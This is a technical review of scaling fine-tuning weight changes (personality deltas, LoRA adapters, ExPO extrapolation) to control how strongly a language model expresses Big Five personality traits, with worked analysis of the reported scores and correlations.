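# Controlling the strength of a personality trait by scaling fine-tuning weight changes

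## What it means to scale a personality weight change

A large language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to produce text from its input. Fine-tuning changes these weights by training the model further on a smaller set of chosen text. For example, a model fine-tuned on enough dialogue from outgoing speakers writes more like an outgoing speaker. Scaling the weight change means subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, multiplying the difference by a number, and adding the result to the original weights. A larger number should strengthen the trait and a smaller one should weaken it, but experiments are needed to show whether this happens and how large the number can be before the text becomes incoherent.

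Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, set out the method for personality traits. They fine-tuned a starting model on dialogues that show one trait at one extreme, high extraversion for example, and took the difference:

δ = θ_trained − θ_start

Here θ stands for the full list of a model's weights, so δ is a list of the same length, with one difference per weight. It is the *personality delta*. Sun and colleagues call it a personality vector, and the wider literature on merging models calls any such difference a task vector. The scaled model is then

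θ(α) = θ_start + αδ

where the number α is the *coefficient*. At α = 0 the formula returns the starting model. At α = 1, the *trained point*, it returns the fine-tuned model exactly. A coefficient of 0.5 moves every weight half of the way from one to the other. The result need not be half as extraverted, since extraversion is a property of the text and one has to measure it there. Nor is it the model as it stood halfway through training, because training generally follows a curved path through the space of possible weights, while θ(0.5) lies on the straight line between the two ends. At α = 2 every weight has moved twice as far as training moved it, to a place that the training run never reached. Values between 0 and 1 are *interpolation* and values above 1 *extrapolation*. A negative coefficient subtracts the delta and pushes the model away from the trait.

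Extrapolation has a simple interpretation in one special case. According to *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025), the weight change from the first epoch (one pass through the training data) is a constant times the negative gradient, the direction in which training error falls fastest. If training takes a single plain step per epoch, doubling that change is equivalent to training with double the step size. Later epochs add an error that depends on the curvature of the training objective, so this interpretation is approximate at best for a model trained over three epochs, like Sun and colleagues'.

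### Low-rank adapters and the squared coefficient

Storing a full δ takes as much space as storing a second model. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed freezing the original weights and training a pair of small matrices beside them, called a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). The adapter changes a weight matrix W by adding the product BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the dimension they share, r, is the rank. The adapter has r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers, while the full matrix has d_in × d_out (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 64, that is about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. An adapter trained to raise a trait is called an *amplifier*, and one trained to lower it is called a *suppressor*.

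The same scaling formula applies within each adapted layer, where δ is the product BA and the scaled layer uses W + αBA. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but writes the coefficient as m.

Adapter software has its own setting called alpha, which is easily confused with the coefficient α. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, the library multiplies every adapter by a fixed scalar, lora_alpha/r in the original method and lora_alpha/√r in a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA. The developer chooses this scalar before training, so it is already part of δ, which α then multiplies.

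A worse mistake is to multiply both A and B by α. The product is then (αB)(αA) = α²BA, so the weight change is scaled by α² instead of α. The default method in AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the guide to an adapter library, does this because it multiplies all of an adapter's parameters, including A and B, by the user's weight.

| Coefficient the user sets | Change if α multiplies the product BA | Change if α multiplies both factors |
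|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 × BA | +1 × BA |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × BA | 0.25 × BA |
| 1 | 1 × BA | 1 × BA |
| 1.5 | 1.5 × BA | 2.25 × BA |
| 2 | 2 × BA | 4 × BA |

The squaring error disappears at 0 and 1, so checking the starting model and the fine-tuned model will not reveal it. Between 0 and 1 the weight change is smaller than intended, and above 1 it is larger; for example, a setting of 2 multiplies it by 4. At −1 the two minus signs cancel, so the change still amplifies the trait at its original strength. AdapterHub has an option that applies the minus sign to B alone, which corrects the direction but still squares the size. Another option merges the products BA and then splits the result into two factors again, which scales correctly. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* makes the same distinction between a "linear" method that works on the factors and an "svd" method that works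 on the product. Working on the factors is also correct for a single adapter if each factor is multiplied by √α (for positive α), or if only B is multiplied by α.

AdapterHub also normalises the user's weights by default. If that means dividing by their sum, a single adapter's weight of 0.5 becomes 1, so the user's setting has no effect.

### Measuring the trait

Most of the experiments use the *Big Five*, the standard traits in personality psychology: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (proneness to worry and distress). Researchers score a model on these traits in three ways.

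The Big Five Inventory is a 44-item questionnaire from human psychology, and a model can answer it by picking options, as a person would. Sun and colleagues distrust that format because they think language models lack the self-awareness to report on themselves reliably. They instead rephrased the items as interview questions, let the model answer in prose, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The questions are still about the model's own character, though, and a model that describes itself as tidy may write untidy plans.

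A *model judge* is a language model that reads a text and scores how strongly it shows a trait. The text can be an answer to any request, so a judge can detect behaviour as well as self-description. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), for example, scores responses from 0 (trait not expressed) to 100 (strongly expressed). Sun and colleagues' GPT-4o scoring is partly a model judge, and they checked whether it agreed with people by having ten people rate 400 of the same answers. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.85 on average, and GPT-4o's scores correlated with the humans' at 0.92.

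Scoring by word count requires no judgement. Sun and colleagues asked each model for a 300-word self-introduction and used the program LIWC-22 to count its words by category. For each trait they picked five categories, rescaled each from 0 to 1, and averaged them. The method is transparent but crude. Their agreeableness set includes both polite words and negative-emotion words, and the formula they print gives every category a positive sign, so part of a real shift in agreeableness could cancel out.

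### The response curve

The *response curve* plots measured expression against α. In an invented example, a judge gives the starting model (α = 0) 30 out of 100 for extraversion, and the scores are 45, 60, 72, 78 and 79 as α rises from 0.5 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The *linear range* runs from 0 to 1, where each step adds 15 points. The fine-tuned model (α = 1) scores 60, and any gain above that at higher α is *overshoot*. The curve flattens near α = 2, which is called *saturation*. Xu and colleagues measured much the same sequence and named its parts the linear, transitional and convergence regions.

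Saturation can occur because the behaviour has reached its limit or because the score has reached the end of the measuring scale, and the cause can't be determined from the curve alone. In Sun and colleagues' data, the model fine-tuned for high openness already scores 5.0 on a scale that ends at 5, so its score could not show overshoot however far the weight change was extrapolated.

The same plot should include a second line for *coherence*, which is whether the output is still grammatical, connected, relevant and free of repetition loops. In the invented case, coherence might stay level up to α = 1.5 and then drop. Xu and colleagues give "food food wonderful ??? service 19% ##" as an example of a restaurant review that has lost coherence. The words still lean positive, so a crude trait measure could count this output as a success. Incoherence may also hide the trait from a judge, and the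 trait curve would then bend down for reasons unrelated to the trait.

### Four claims that "graded control" can make

The weakest claim is that the response is monotonic, meaning that increasing α never reduces the trait. *Persona Cartography* (2026), which trained Big Five amplifiers and suppressors for six models, reports that its adapters move the target trait "largely monotonically with scale". A monotonic response can still give poor control, since the whole change might happen between α = 0.8 and α = 1.

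Linearity is a stronger condition, requiring that equal steps in α produce equal steps in the trait. Researchers often support it with a correlation coefficient, and Sun and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between α and questionnaire score when they vary α over twenty values from 0.1 to 2.0. A high correlation does not establish linearity on its own, because a curve that rises in equal steps up to α = 1.2 and then stays flat up to 2.0 still correlates with α at 0.93 over the same values. Checking for linearity therefore also requires looking at the curve.

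Whether a response is linear also depends on the scale of measurement. Xu and colleagues take the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities a model assigns to two prepared answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. They find that the response on this log-odds scale is linear at small coefficients. The same response is curved when converted to probabilities, since log-odds of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. A response can therefore level off when measured as a percentage while still being linear in log-odds.

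Someone who has measured extraversion on one model may also want to predict which α to use for neuroticism, or for another model, before running any test. A curve that fits existing measurements well does not show that such predictions will be accurate. Xu and colleagues' formula accounts for over 95% of the variation in most of their settings, but they fitted its parameters to those same measurements.

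Finally, someone may claim that scaling doesn't affect the other four traits, the model's skills, or its coherence. This claim is largely independent of the others, since extraversion could scale perfectly linearly while the model's arithmetic got much worse. *Persona Cartography* makes a limited version of the claim, that the model maintains its performance on capability benchmarks "at moderate scales". Xu and colleagues find a steady trade-off, in which stronger control increases the target trait but makes the text less coherent and less on-task.

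### Why α has no common unit

Prediction across models is difficult because α counts multiples of the weight change from one training run, so α = 1 means as much change as that run made. The norm of δ, its length in weight space (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), measures the size of this change. The norm depends on choices that have little to do with personality. *DisTaC* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of steps, the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) and the optimiser.

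They also measured the effect of one of these, the learning rate, by fine-tuning CLIP, an image-recognition model, on eight tasks at two learning rates, one ten times the other, for the same number of steps. The higher rate produced weight changes five to seven times as long, so the slow run would need a coefficient of 5 to 7 to move the weights as far as the fast run does at α = 1. These were vision models, but the cause isn't specific to images. Personality experiments also vary in learning rate and batch size. Sun and colleagues trained their Llama models at a learning rate of 0.000005 with batches of 64 examples, and their Qwen models at twice that rate with batches of 32, so an α of 1.5 may not change the weights by the same amount in both.

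Reporting the length α‖δ‖ alongside α would help only partly, because two changes of equal length can point in different directions, one mostly towards the trait and the other mostly towards a chatty style that came with the training dialogues. Yoshida and colleagues warn that simply rescaling a weight change to a chosen length can badly hurt accuracy on the task it was trained for, and their method retrains the model afterwards to repair the damage.

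*Task Alignment* (2026) found that deltas had very uneven lengths where tasks and training protocols differed, but comparable lengths in a benchmark that used one protocol throughout. It is therefore reasonable to compare coefficients across traits when one team trained every delta in the same way. But one team's report that text breaks down at α = 2 gives little guidance on a delta for another team's model unless the report includes the training settings, or at least the norms.

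## Earlier evidence from task and preference training

Sun and colleagues took their scaling formula from *task arithmetic*, a method that Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2022 for editing a model's skills. In task arithmetic, the delta comes from fine-tuning on a task, such as sorting one kind of image. Adding the delta to the original model gives it the skill, and subtracting the delta removes the skill. In 2024 another team improved already trained chat models by scaling the delta from their last stage of training above α = 1. Neither result concerned personality, but together they made it plausible that scaling a delta could control a trait's strength, because a delta still works at strengths other than the trained one and sometimes works better.

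### Task arithmetic and its coefficient sweeps

Task arithmetic has two standard tests. In the addition test, researchers sum the deltas from several tasks and add them to the original model with a shared coefficient, aiming for one model that does every task well. In the negation test, they subtract one task's delta, aiming for a model that fails at that task but still does everything else.

Researchers usually choose the coefficient by building a model at each of 21 values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and scoring each one on a small part of the data held out from training. When adding weight changes, they choose the coefficient with the highest average accuracy. When subtracting them, they choose the one with the lowest accuracy on the target task, provided the model keeps at least 95% of its performance on a separate control task.

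*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) still uses both tests and reports results for ordinary fine-tuning on six models from the CLIP (image) and T5 (text) families. A single model with all the deltas added reached 77% to 91% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task separately. After negation, accuracy on the target task was 20% to 24% for three of the models and 40% to 43% for the other three.

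These sweeps are weak evidence that the coefficient works as a dial. They were run for tuning, so the main reported result is the score at the best coefficient, without the shape of the curve around it. They also stop at α = 1, so they can't show overshoot. They do show that a model can stay useful at points in weight space that no training run visited. The 95% rule is also worth borrowing, since someone scaling a personality delta could look for the largest α that keeps coherence above a fixed share of its starting value.

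### Extrapolating past preference training

Developers usually train a chat model in two stages after its initial training on large amounts of text. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. The second, preference training, trains it to favour answers that people, or a model used in their place, rate more highly. Two common preference training methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to get high scores from a separate reward model, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers.

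A blend of the weights from before and after preference training usually performs somewhere between the two. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, turned this observation around. Perhaps the preference-trained model is itself a blend of the SFT model and some better model further along the same line, in which case one could reach the better model by continuing in that direction. Their method, ExPO, uses the formula

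θ_new = θ_pref + k(θ_pref − θ_SFT) = θ_SFT + (1 + k)δ

where δ is the weight change from preference training. Zheng and colleagues call their coefficient α, but it counts only the distance beyond the trained point, so it appears here as k. Converting it means adding one: their 0.5 is α = 1.5. If the preference-trained model stands two thirds of the way to the hypothetical better one, then α = 1.5 reaches it exactly.

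They tried this on twelve openly available models with between 1.8 and 70 billion parameters. For each model, they built versions at several values of α from 1.1 to 1.5 and had them answer prompts from a preference dataset called UltraFeedback. They kept the α whose answers earned the highest average score from a reward model that had not been used to train any of the twelve. They then tested the chosen version on separate benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set of GPT-4 answers. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects for GPT-4's preference for long answers, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

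| Model | Best α | Win rate, α = 1 → best α | GSM8K, α = 1 → best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| zephyr-7b-alpha | 1.3 | 10.0% → 13.6% | 14.0% → 28.3% |
| zephyr-7b-beta | 1.1 | 13.2% → 14.0% | 11.4% → 27.3% |
| starling-7b-alpha | 1.2 | 18.3% → 19.5% | 62.3% → 61.6% |
| starling-7b-beta | 1.5 | 25.8% → 26.4% | 66.6% → 65.7% |
| snorkel-7b | 1.3 | 24.0% → 26.4% | 36.1% → 34.8% |
| llama3-8b-iter | 1.3 | 36.0% → 37.8% | 67.3% → 59.6% |
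| internlm2-1.8b | 1.5 | 4.0% → 4.3% | 30.4% → 31.2% |
| internlm2-7b | 1.5 | 18.3% → 22.7% | 27.1% → 30.5% |
| internlm2-20b | 1.5 | 24.9% → 27.2% | 61.3% → 62.8% |
| tulu-2-dpo-7b | 1.5 | 10.2% → 11.7% | 27.3% → 26.7% |
| tulu-2-dpo-13b | 1.5 | 15.5% → 17.6% | 38.3% → 38.8% |
| tulu-2-dpo-70b | 1.5 | 21.2% → 25.7% | 62.6% → 59.4% |

Every win rate rose, and so did every score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10. The MT-Bench gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.66 points. The median rise in win rate was about 2 percentage points with the length correction and about 3.7 without it, which suggests that much of the raw improvement came from longer answers.

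The point where gains turn into losses depends on the measure. On the reward model's score, five of the twelve models peaked between α = 1.1 and α = 1.3 and did worse beyond that. The other seven did best at 1.5, the largest value tried, so their peaks may lie further out. Six of the twelve models lost accuracy on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K at the coefficients that gave them their highest reward scores, and llama3-8b-iter lost almost eight points. But both zephyr models roughly doubled their mathematics scores or better. The average over six general benchmarks, including GSM8K, rose slightly overall and hides these swings.

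### Does preference training stop short?

Zheng and colleagues explain the gains by supposing that preference training ends before it reaches the best point on its own line. Let Ω(θ) stand for how well a model with weights θ matches human preferences. For a small step beyond the trained point,

Ω(θ_pref + kδ) ≈ Ω(θ_pref) + k ∇Ω(θ_pref)·δ

The last term is the slope of Ω in the direction of δ, multiplied by the distance. If quality was still rising when training stopped, the slope is positive and a further step helps. The paper gives two reasons why quality might still be rising. Preference training normally penalizes straying far from the SFT model, and the training signal is noisy because it comes from ratings of individual texts.

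This approximation is linear in k, so it predicts that the gain keeps growing as k increases. A peak requires curvature; if the initial slope is g and the curve bends down at a rate c, the gain is gk − ck²/2, which is largest at k = g/c and returns to zero at k = 2g/c. If this simple formula holds, a model that peaks at α = 1.3 would be no better than its trained version by α = 1.6.

Zheng and colleagues tested the explanation better in a controlled experiment. They trained one SFT model with DPO on 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the same 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each resulting model. If the problem is that training stops too early, the shorter runs should gain more from extrapolation.

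| Share of data | Reward at α = 1 | Best reward | Best α | Win rate, α = 1 → best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 4.79 | 26 | 9.1% → 14.7% |
| 10% | 3.59 | 5.82 | 9 | 10.4% → 16.3% |
| 20% | 4.37 | 6.08 | 3.5 | 12.9% → 21.3% |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.80 | 1.5 | 14.6% → 16.6% |
| 100% | 5.66 | 5.81 | 1.3 | 17.3% → 20.2% |

The three shorter runs gained between 1.66 and 2.23 points of reward, while the full run gained only 0.15. The model trained on a fifth of the data even overtook the fully trained one when each used its best coefficient.

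The column of best coefficients is also a good illustration of why α has no common unit. A value of 26 sounds extreme, but it multiplies the result of about 24 training steps, against nearly 480 for the full run. Multiplying each best α by the share of data gives 1.3, 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 1.3, so a twentyfold spread in α shrinks to roughly twofold. (This is only a rough correction, because the weights don't move the same distance at every step.)

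Stopping short can't fully explain the results, though, because extrapolation doesn't take all five deltas to the same best reward, as it would if they differed only in length. Zheng and colleagues think that the smallest datasets gave an inaccurate direction, while the larger ones taught the model shortcuts, above all that longer answers are preferred. The preferred answers in the training data averaged 319 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the rejected ones 277. With the 40% model, a very small extrapolation made the answers much longer without a lasting gain in reward. Raising the learning rate or repeating the 20% data for more epochs also raised the reward at α = 1 but lowered the best reward that extrapolation could reach.

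To check whether extrapolation's advantage came from the 1,000 extra prompts used to choose α, Zheng and colleagues trained each model further on those prompts with their preference labels. The 5% model gained 0.20 points of reward, compared with 1.66 from extrapolation, and the fully trained model lost 0.02. It seems that most of these models could still improve by moving further along their own delta, and that how far they could usefully move depended on what else the delta contained.

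### Why a trait is a different case

Part of the argument also applies to personality. The first-order formula holds for any smooth measure, including a judge's score for extraversion. So if that score is still rising at α = 1, a slightly larger α should raise it further.

Scaling can push a model past the point where its answers are best, but extraversion has no such point. A speaker who is more outgoing than anyone would want is still more outgoing, so a judge who scores only the trait should keep giving higher marks until they reach the top of the scale or the text becomes incoherent. Answer length in the ExPO experiments also has no best value of its own, although reward was typically highest for answers of 500 to 600 tokens. Scaling a personality delta might similarly keep strengthening the trait after the answers have stopped being pleasant to read.

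There is also little reason to think that a personality delta stops short in Zheng and colleagues' sense. Sun and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so if the training succeeds, the model at α = 1 already matches the example dialogues, and a higher α goes past them rather than completing unfinished training. Sun and colleagues report that traits keep strengthening above α = 1, but that result needs a separate explanation.

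Zheng and colleagues also found that extrapolation fails for some supervised deltas. When they extrapolated the difference between Mistral 7B before and after its instruction training, with α from 1.1 to 1.5, the reward fell. They also tried pairs of models where neither was trained from the other. Extrapolation gave no improvement when the two models shared a base model, and the result collapsed when they didn't. These last two failures don't apply to a personality delta, which is always the difference between a starting model and a model trained from it. The Mistral failure is more relevant, but it concerns preference reward. The extrapolated model may well have shown more of what its instruction training taught and been less liked as a result.

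### Later tests of extrapolation

The peer-reviewed version of the ExPO work, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), shifts the emphasis to extrapolation as a way to shorten training. With extrapolation, a DPO model trained for only 20% of the steps outperforms the fully trained one.

*PEO* (2025) applies the idea to two goals at once, helpfulness and harmlessness. It searched extrapolation weights from 0.1 to 2.0, and the best settings were 0.75 for one goal and 0.50 for the other on both a first-generation and a third-generation Llama model. This is consistent with quality peaking at a moderate extrapolation distance.

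*Extrapolation Merging* (2025) reports that extrapolation also works at the SFT stage. It argues that preference training leaves only a narrow direction for improvement because the SFT model is already in a fairly good position. This may conflict with the Mistral result because the teams used different models and tests. One failed example is not enough to rule out extrapolating supervised deltas in general.

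The clearest limits come from a related kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether answers are right, without using human preferences. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from the weights at steps 0 and 300 of a run and tested the results on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems. As α increased, accuracy rose, peaked around α = 3 (equivalent to step 900), and then fell. The paper attributes the decline to error in the direction of the weight change, because 300 steps give an imprecise estimate of where training is heading and α multiplies that error.

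*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) measured such an error directly. It fitted a line to the first 75 steps of training a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and compared the predicted weights with those that training later produced. Predictions further ahead matched the direction of the real weight change less closely and overestimated its size more. This is a problem when extrapolation is meant to replace further training, but it matters less when adjusting a personality trait, because the result doesn't have to match what further training would have produced. Multiplied error is still a danger in both cases, and unlike the argument from a best value, it gives a reason to expect trouble at high α even when the trait has no peak.

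*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) comes closest in this literature to scaling a trait. It scales the difference between two checkpoints of a model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. The checkpoints, at α = 0 and α = 1, tend to fail in different ways. As α increased, fewer programs exceeded their resource limits and more gave wrong answers. This shift continued across the range from α = −0.5 to α = 1.5, which extends beyond both checkpoints, while the share of problems solved hardly changed. At more extreme values the shift continued, but the solve rate dropped because format errors rose sharply, mostly when the model reached its token limit.

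## Ten Big Five weight changes scaled from 0.1 to 2.0

Experiments on tasks and preferences can only make it plausible that a delta controls the strength of a personality trait, and Sun and colleagues tested this directly. They trained ten personality deltas, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait, and added each one to the starting model at twenty coefficients α, from 0.1 to 2.0 in steps of 0.1. This gave 200 scaled versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they ran the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They conclude that trait expression follows α closely and keeps growing beyond the trained point, α = 1. Their printed scores support the claim that expression follows α better than the claim that it keeps growing. For low agreeableness, more than 90% of the total change in score happens by α = 1.

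### Training data with two levels per trait

The training dialogues came from a dataset that Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, built in two stages. They started with about 846,000 Facebook posts whose authors had Big Five scores, reduced each score to "high" or "low", and trained one text generator per trait on the posts. They then took 10,000 everyday social scenes from an existing dialogue collection and had a general language model write the second speaker's reply, with a trait generator influencing its choice of words. At each step their method adds up two sets of scores for the possible next tokens:

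z = z_base + γ z_expert

Here z_base comes from the general model, z_expert comes from the trait generator, and γ sets the generator's influence. Each scene received ten replies, one for each end of each trait, for a total of 100,000 single-exchange dialogues.

The data therefore has no label for a moderate level of a trait. If a model at α = 0.5 sounds moderately extraverted, that comes from the scaling, because nobody trained it on a set of moderately extraverted dialogues. The labels are also imperfect, and some examples probably show their trait weakly or not at all. A separate classifier that Li and colleagues trained to recognise trait levels agreed with the intended level for 80% of the generators' texts, compared with 94% for real posts.

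Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model on each of the ten 10,000-dialogue subsets. With their batch sizes and three epochs, each Llama delta took about 470 training steps and each Qwen delta about 940. They mention no low-rank adapter, so each delta appears to cover all of the model's weights. They used supervised fine-tuning because, they say, Li and colleagues had found it better than DPO for instilling personality. But Li and colleagues report no substantial difference between the two on personality tests, although supervised fine-tuning did better on reasoning benchmarks with their larger model. Deltas from preference training might respond differently to scaling.

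### The interview test

The scaled models took the interview version of the Big Five Inventory under the instruction "Imagine you are a real person rather than a language model". The instruction doesn't mention any trait, so differences between the scaled models come from their weights. GPT-4o rated the answers using a description of the trait, and a score of 3 meant neutral. Sun and colleagues ran each experiment five times with some randomness in the model's word choice.

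The result depends partly on this set-up. In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) warn that small changes in wording or role-play framing can substantially shift scores, including a judge's scores for open-ended answers. Even the score at α = 0 varies between tests. When Li and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct rate the inventory's statements from 1 to 5, it scored 3.0 or 3.1 on every trait. In the interviews, its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored from 2.57 for neuroticism to 4.24 for openness and agreeableness. The models also differ, so the test format may not explain all of the variation.

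The sweep also measured each delta only on its own trait, so it can't show whether, for example, the extraversion delta changes conscientiousness as α grows. But Sun and colleagues noticed that raising neuroticism too far can make the model's tone slightly aggressive, which suggests some effect on agreeableness.

### Unequal steps on a five-point scale

The paper reports scores for the starting model (α = 0) and for each fine-tuned model (α = 1). The table below gives those scores for Llama, followed by three columns calculated by extending a straight line through the two scores.

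| Delta | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 1 | Change | Straight line at α = 2 | α where the line reaches 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High openness | 4.24 | 5.00 | +0.76 | 5.76 | 1.00 |
| Low openness | 4.24 | 2.06 | −2.18 | −0.12 | 1.49 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.65 | 4.89 | +1.24 | 6.13 | 1.09 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.65 | 2.02 | −1.63 | 0.39 | 1.63 |
| High extraversion | 2.80 | 4.48 | +1.68 | 6.16 | 1.31 |
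| Low extraversion | 2.80 | 1.95 | −0.85 | 1.10 | 2.12 |
| High agreeableness | 4.24 | 4.69 | +0.45 | 5.14 | 1.69 |
| Low agreeableness | 4.24 | 1.33 | −2.91 | −1.58 | 1.11 |
| High neuroticism | 2.57 | 4.38 | +1.81 | 6.19 | 1.34 |
| Low neuroticism | 2.57 | 2.20 | −0.37 | 1.83 | 4.24 |

The same coefficient has very different effects on different weight changes. At α = 1, the low-agreeableness change moves the score by 2.91 points and the high-agreeableness change by only 0.45. The starting model is already agreeable, so its score can rise by at most 0.76 points but can fall by 3.24. This explains only part of the difference, since the low-neuroticism change lowers the neuroticism score by just 0.37 of a possible 1.57 points.

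The weak effect of low neuroticism may come from the training data. Li and colleagues fine-tuned their own 8-billion-parameter model on the same dialogues, and the low settings that worked least well were again extraversion (2.7) and neuroticism (2.5). Their 70-billion-parameter model reached 1.2 and 1.1 on those two traits, so a larger model could learn them from the same data. (Their prompts also named the trait and its level, which makes the scores only roughly comparable with the interviews.)

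The differences also limit how finely each trait can be controlled. If the score changes evenly between α = 0 and α = 1, raising α by 0.1 moves it by 0.29 points for low agreeableness but only 0.04 for low neuroticism. Li and colleagues report that repeated runs of their 8-billion-parameter models often varied by 0.1 to 0.2 points, and sometimes by up to 0.5. With similar variation here and only five runs per setting, neighbouring coefficients for low neuroticism would be hard to tell apart.

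### Where the curves have to flatten

For eight of the ten deltas, the straight line leaves the questionnaire's scale before α = 2, so their scores can't be linear over the whole range. High openness reaches the limit at α = 1, and high conscientiousness and low agreeableness would reach it shortly afterwards. Only low extraversion and low neuroticism could stay linear up to α = 2, so they are the most useful for checking whether trait expression is linear beyond the trained point.

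Sun and colleagues plot the scores at the other coefficients without tabulating them, but they report that agreeableness ranges from 1.1 to 4.9. The low-agreeableness delta had already reduced the score to 1.33 at α = 1, so doubling the coefficient could lower it by at most about 0.23 more, or 8% of the change over the first unit of α. The high-agreeableness delta raised the score by 0.45 to 4.69 at α = 1, and could raise it by at most 0.21 more after that. On average, the low-agreeableness curve is therefore nearly flat above α = 1, while the high-agreeableness curve continues at up to about half its earlier slope.

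The flattening in scores doesn't show whether the model's behaviour has stopped changing. A score of 1.1 is close to the lowest the judge can give, so a model that is hostile in every answer will score about the same as one that is viciously hostile in every answer. Scores could also start to flatten before they reach the end of the scale, as in the logistic account of saturation, where each further step in α adds less to a probability already near its limit.

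### How much a correlation above 0.9 allows

Sun and colleagues report a correlation above 0.9 between α and the questionnaire score, significant at p < 0.05. With twenty points, any correlation above about 0.44 is significant at that level, so the size of the correlation matters more. Even with a correlation above 0.9, the relationship can flatten considerably.

Consider again the curve that rises in equal steps up to α = 1.2 and then stays flat up to 2.0. Counting both α and the score in steps of 0.1, the twenty scores are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12, followed by eight more twelves. The correlation divides the sum of the products of the deviations from the two means by the square root of the product of their squared sums:

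r = 407 / √(665 × 288.2) = 0.93

The curve is flat over two fifths of the range, but its correlation is still well above 0.9. The reported agreeableness scores lead to a similar result. If the low delta takes the score in a straight line from 4.24 to 1.33 at α = 1, and then in another straight line to 1.1 at α = 2, the correlation has an absolute value of 0.91, even though the second line is less than a tenth as steep as the first.

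The paper also does not state whether the correlation was calculated separately for the high and low deltas or for both together. It plots both on one axis from −2.0 to 2.0, with the high deltas to the right of zero and the low deltas to the left. Combining them makes a high correlation much easier to get, because the difference between the high and low models then counts as part of the trend. The table gives the correlation for several invented curves under each method, assuming that the high and low deltas have equal and opposite effects.

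| Shape of the curve | One side (20 points) | Both sides together (40 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to 2.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Straight to 1.2, then flat | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Straight to 1.0, then flat | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Straight to 0.5, then flat | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Straight to 0.3, then flat | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Full effect at every α from 0.1 | undefined | 0.88 |

In the last row, the smallest α gives the full trait and larger ones add nothing, yet the correlation is still 0.88 when the high and low sides are combined. If Sun and colleagues combined the two sides, a correlation above 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that the trait strengthens gradually with α. Most of that correlation could come from high and low deltas having opposite effects.

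The high-openness scores are some evidence that the two sides were combined. That delta reaches the maximum of 5.0 at α = 1, so a straight rise followed by a flat line would give 0.88 for its side alone, below the reported figure. A curve that stays at the maximum from α = 1 onwards can reach at most 0.914, and only with a sudden jump just before α = 1. The paper's "above 0.9" may also describe the traits only approximately, since the paper later gives the same result as "≈ 0.9".

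A correlation above 0.9 on each side separately would rule out a switch and most early saturation. If the correlation was instead calculated on both sides pooled, the main evidence of grading is the paper's statement that scores at α below 1 lie between those of the starting model and the fine-tuned one. That is good evidence for a graded response during interpolation, but little evidence that equal increases in α produce equal changes in score.

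### Comparison with changing neurons

The range of 1.1 to 4.9 for agreeableness is much wider than the 3.0 to 4.2 that Sun and colleagues obtained with NPTI, another adjustable method. *Neuron-Based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models* (Deng, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPTI, which leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activity while it writes.

A neuron in this context is one unit inside a layer, and its activation is the number it produces for the current token. Deng and colleagues prompted a model to answer questions as an agreeable person and then as a disagreeable one, and recorded how often each neuron's activation was above zero. They assigned a neuron to one side of the trait if the two frequencies differed by more than 10 percentage points. To make the model more agreeable, they prevent the neurons on the disagreeable side from going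 above zero. To every neuron on the agreeable side they add

γ × a₉₅ × f(d)

where a₉₅ is a high value for that neuron (the 95th percentile of its normal activations), d is the difference between its two frequencies, f gives more weight to neurons with a larger difference, and γ sets the strength.

γ looks much like α, but setting it to 0 doesn't restore the original model. At γ = 0, the formula adds nothing to the agreeable neurons but still holds the disagreeable ones at or below zero, and this constraint stays the same as γ rises. With a personality delta, the whole change scales with α and disappears at α = 0.

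Sun and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 2.0, using the same values as for α. The neuron method reached a maximum agreeableness score of 4.2, while the starting model scores 4.24, so the method did not make the model noticeably more agreeable at any setting. This is hard to reconcile with the method's original tests. Deng and colleagues added the score for agreeable answers to the score for disagreeable ones, each out of 5, and obtained 9.64 out of 10 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A model they fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter scored 9.87, so the two methods were almost equally effective.

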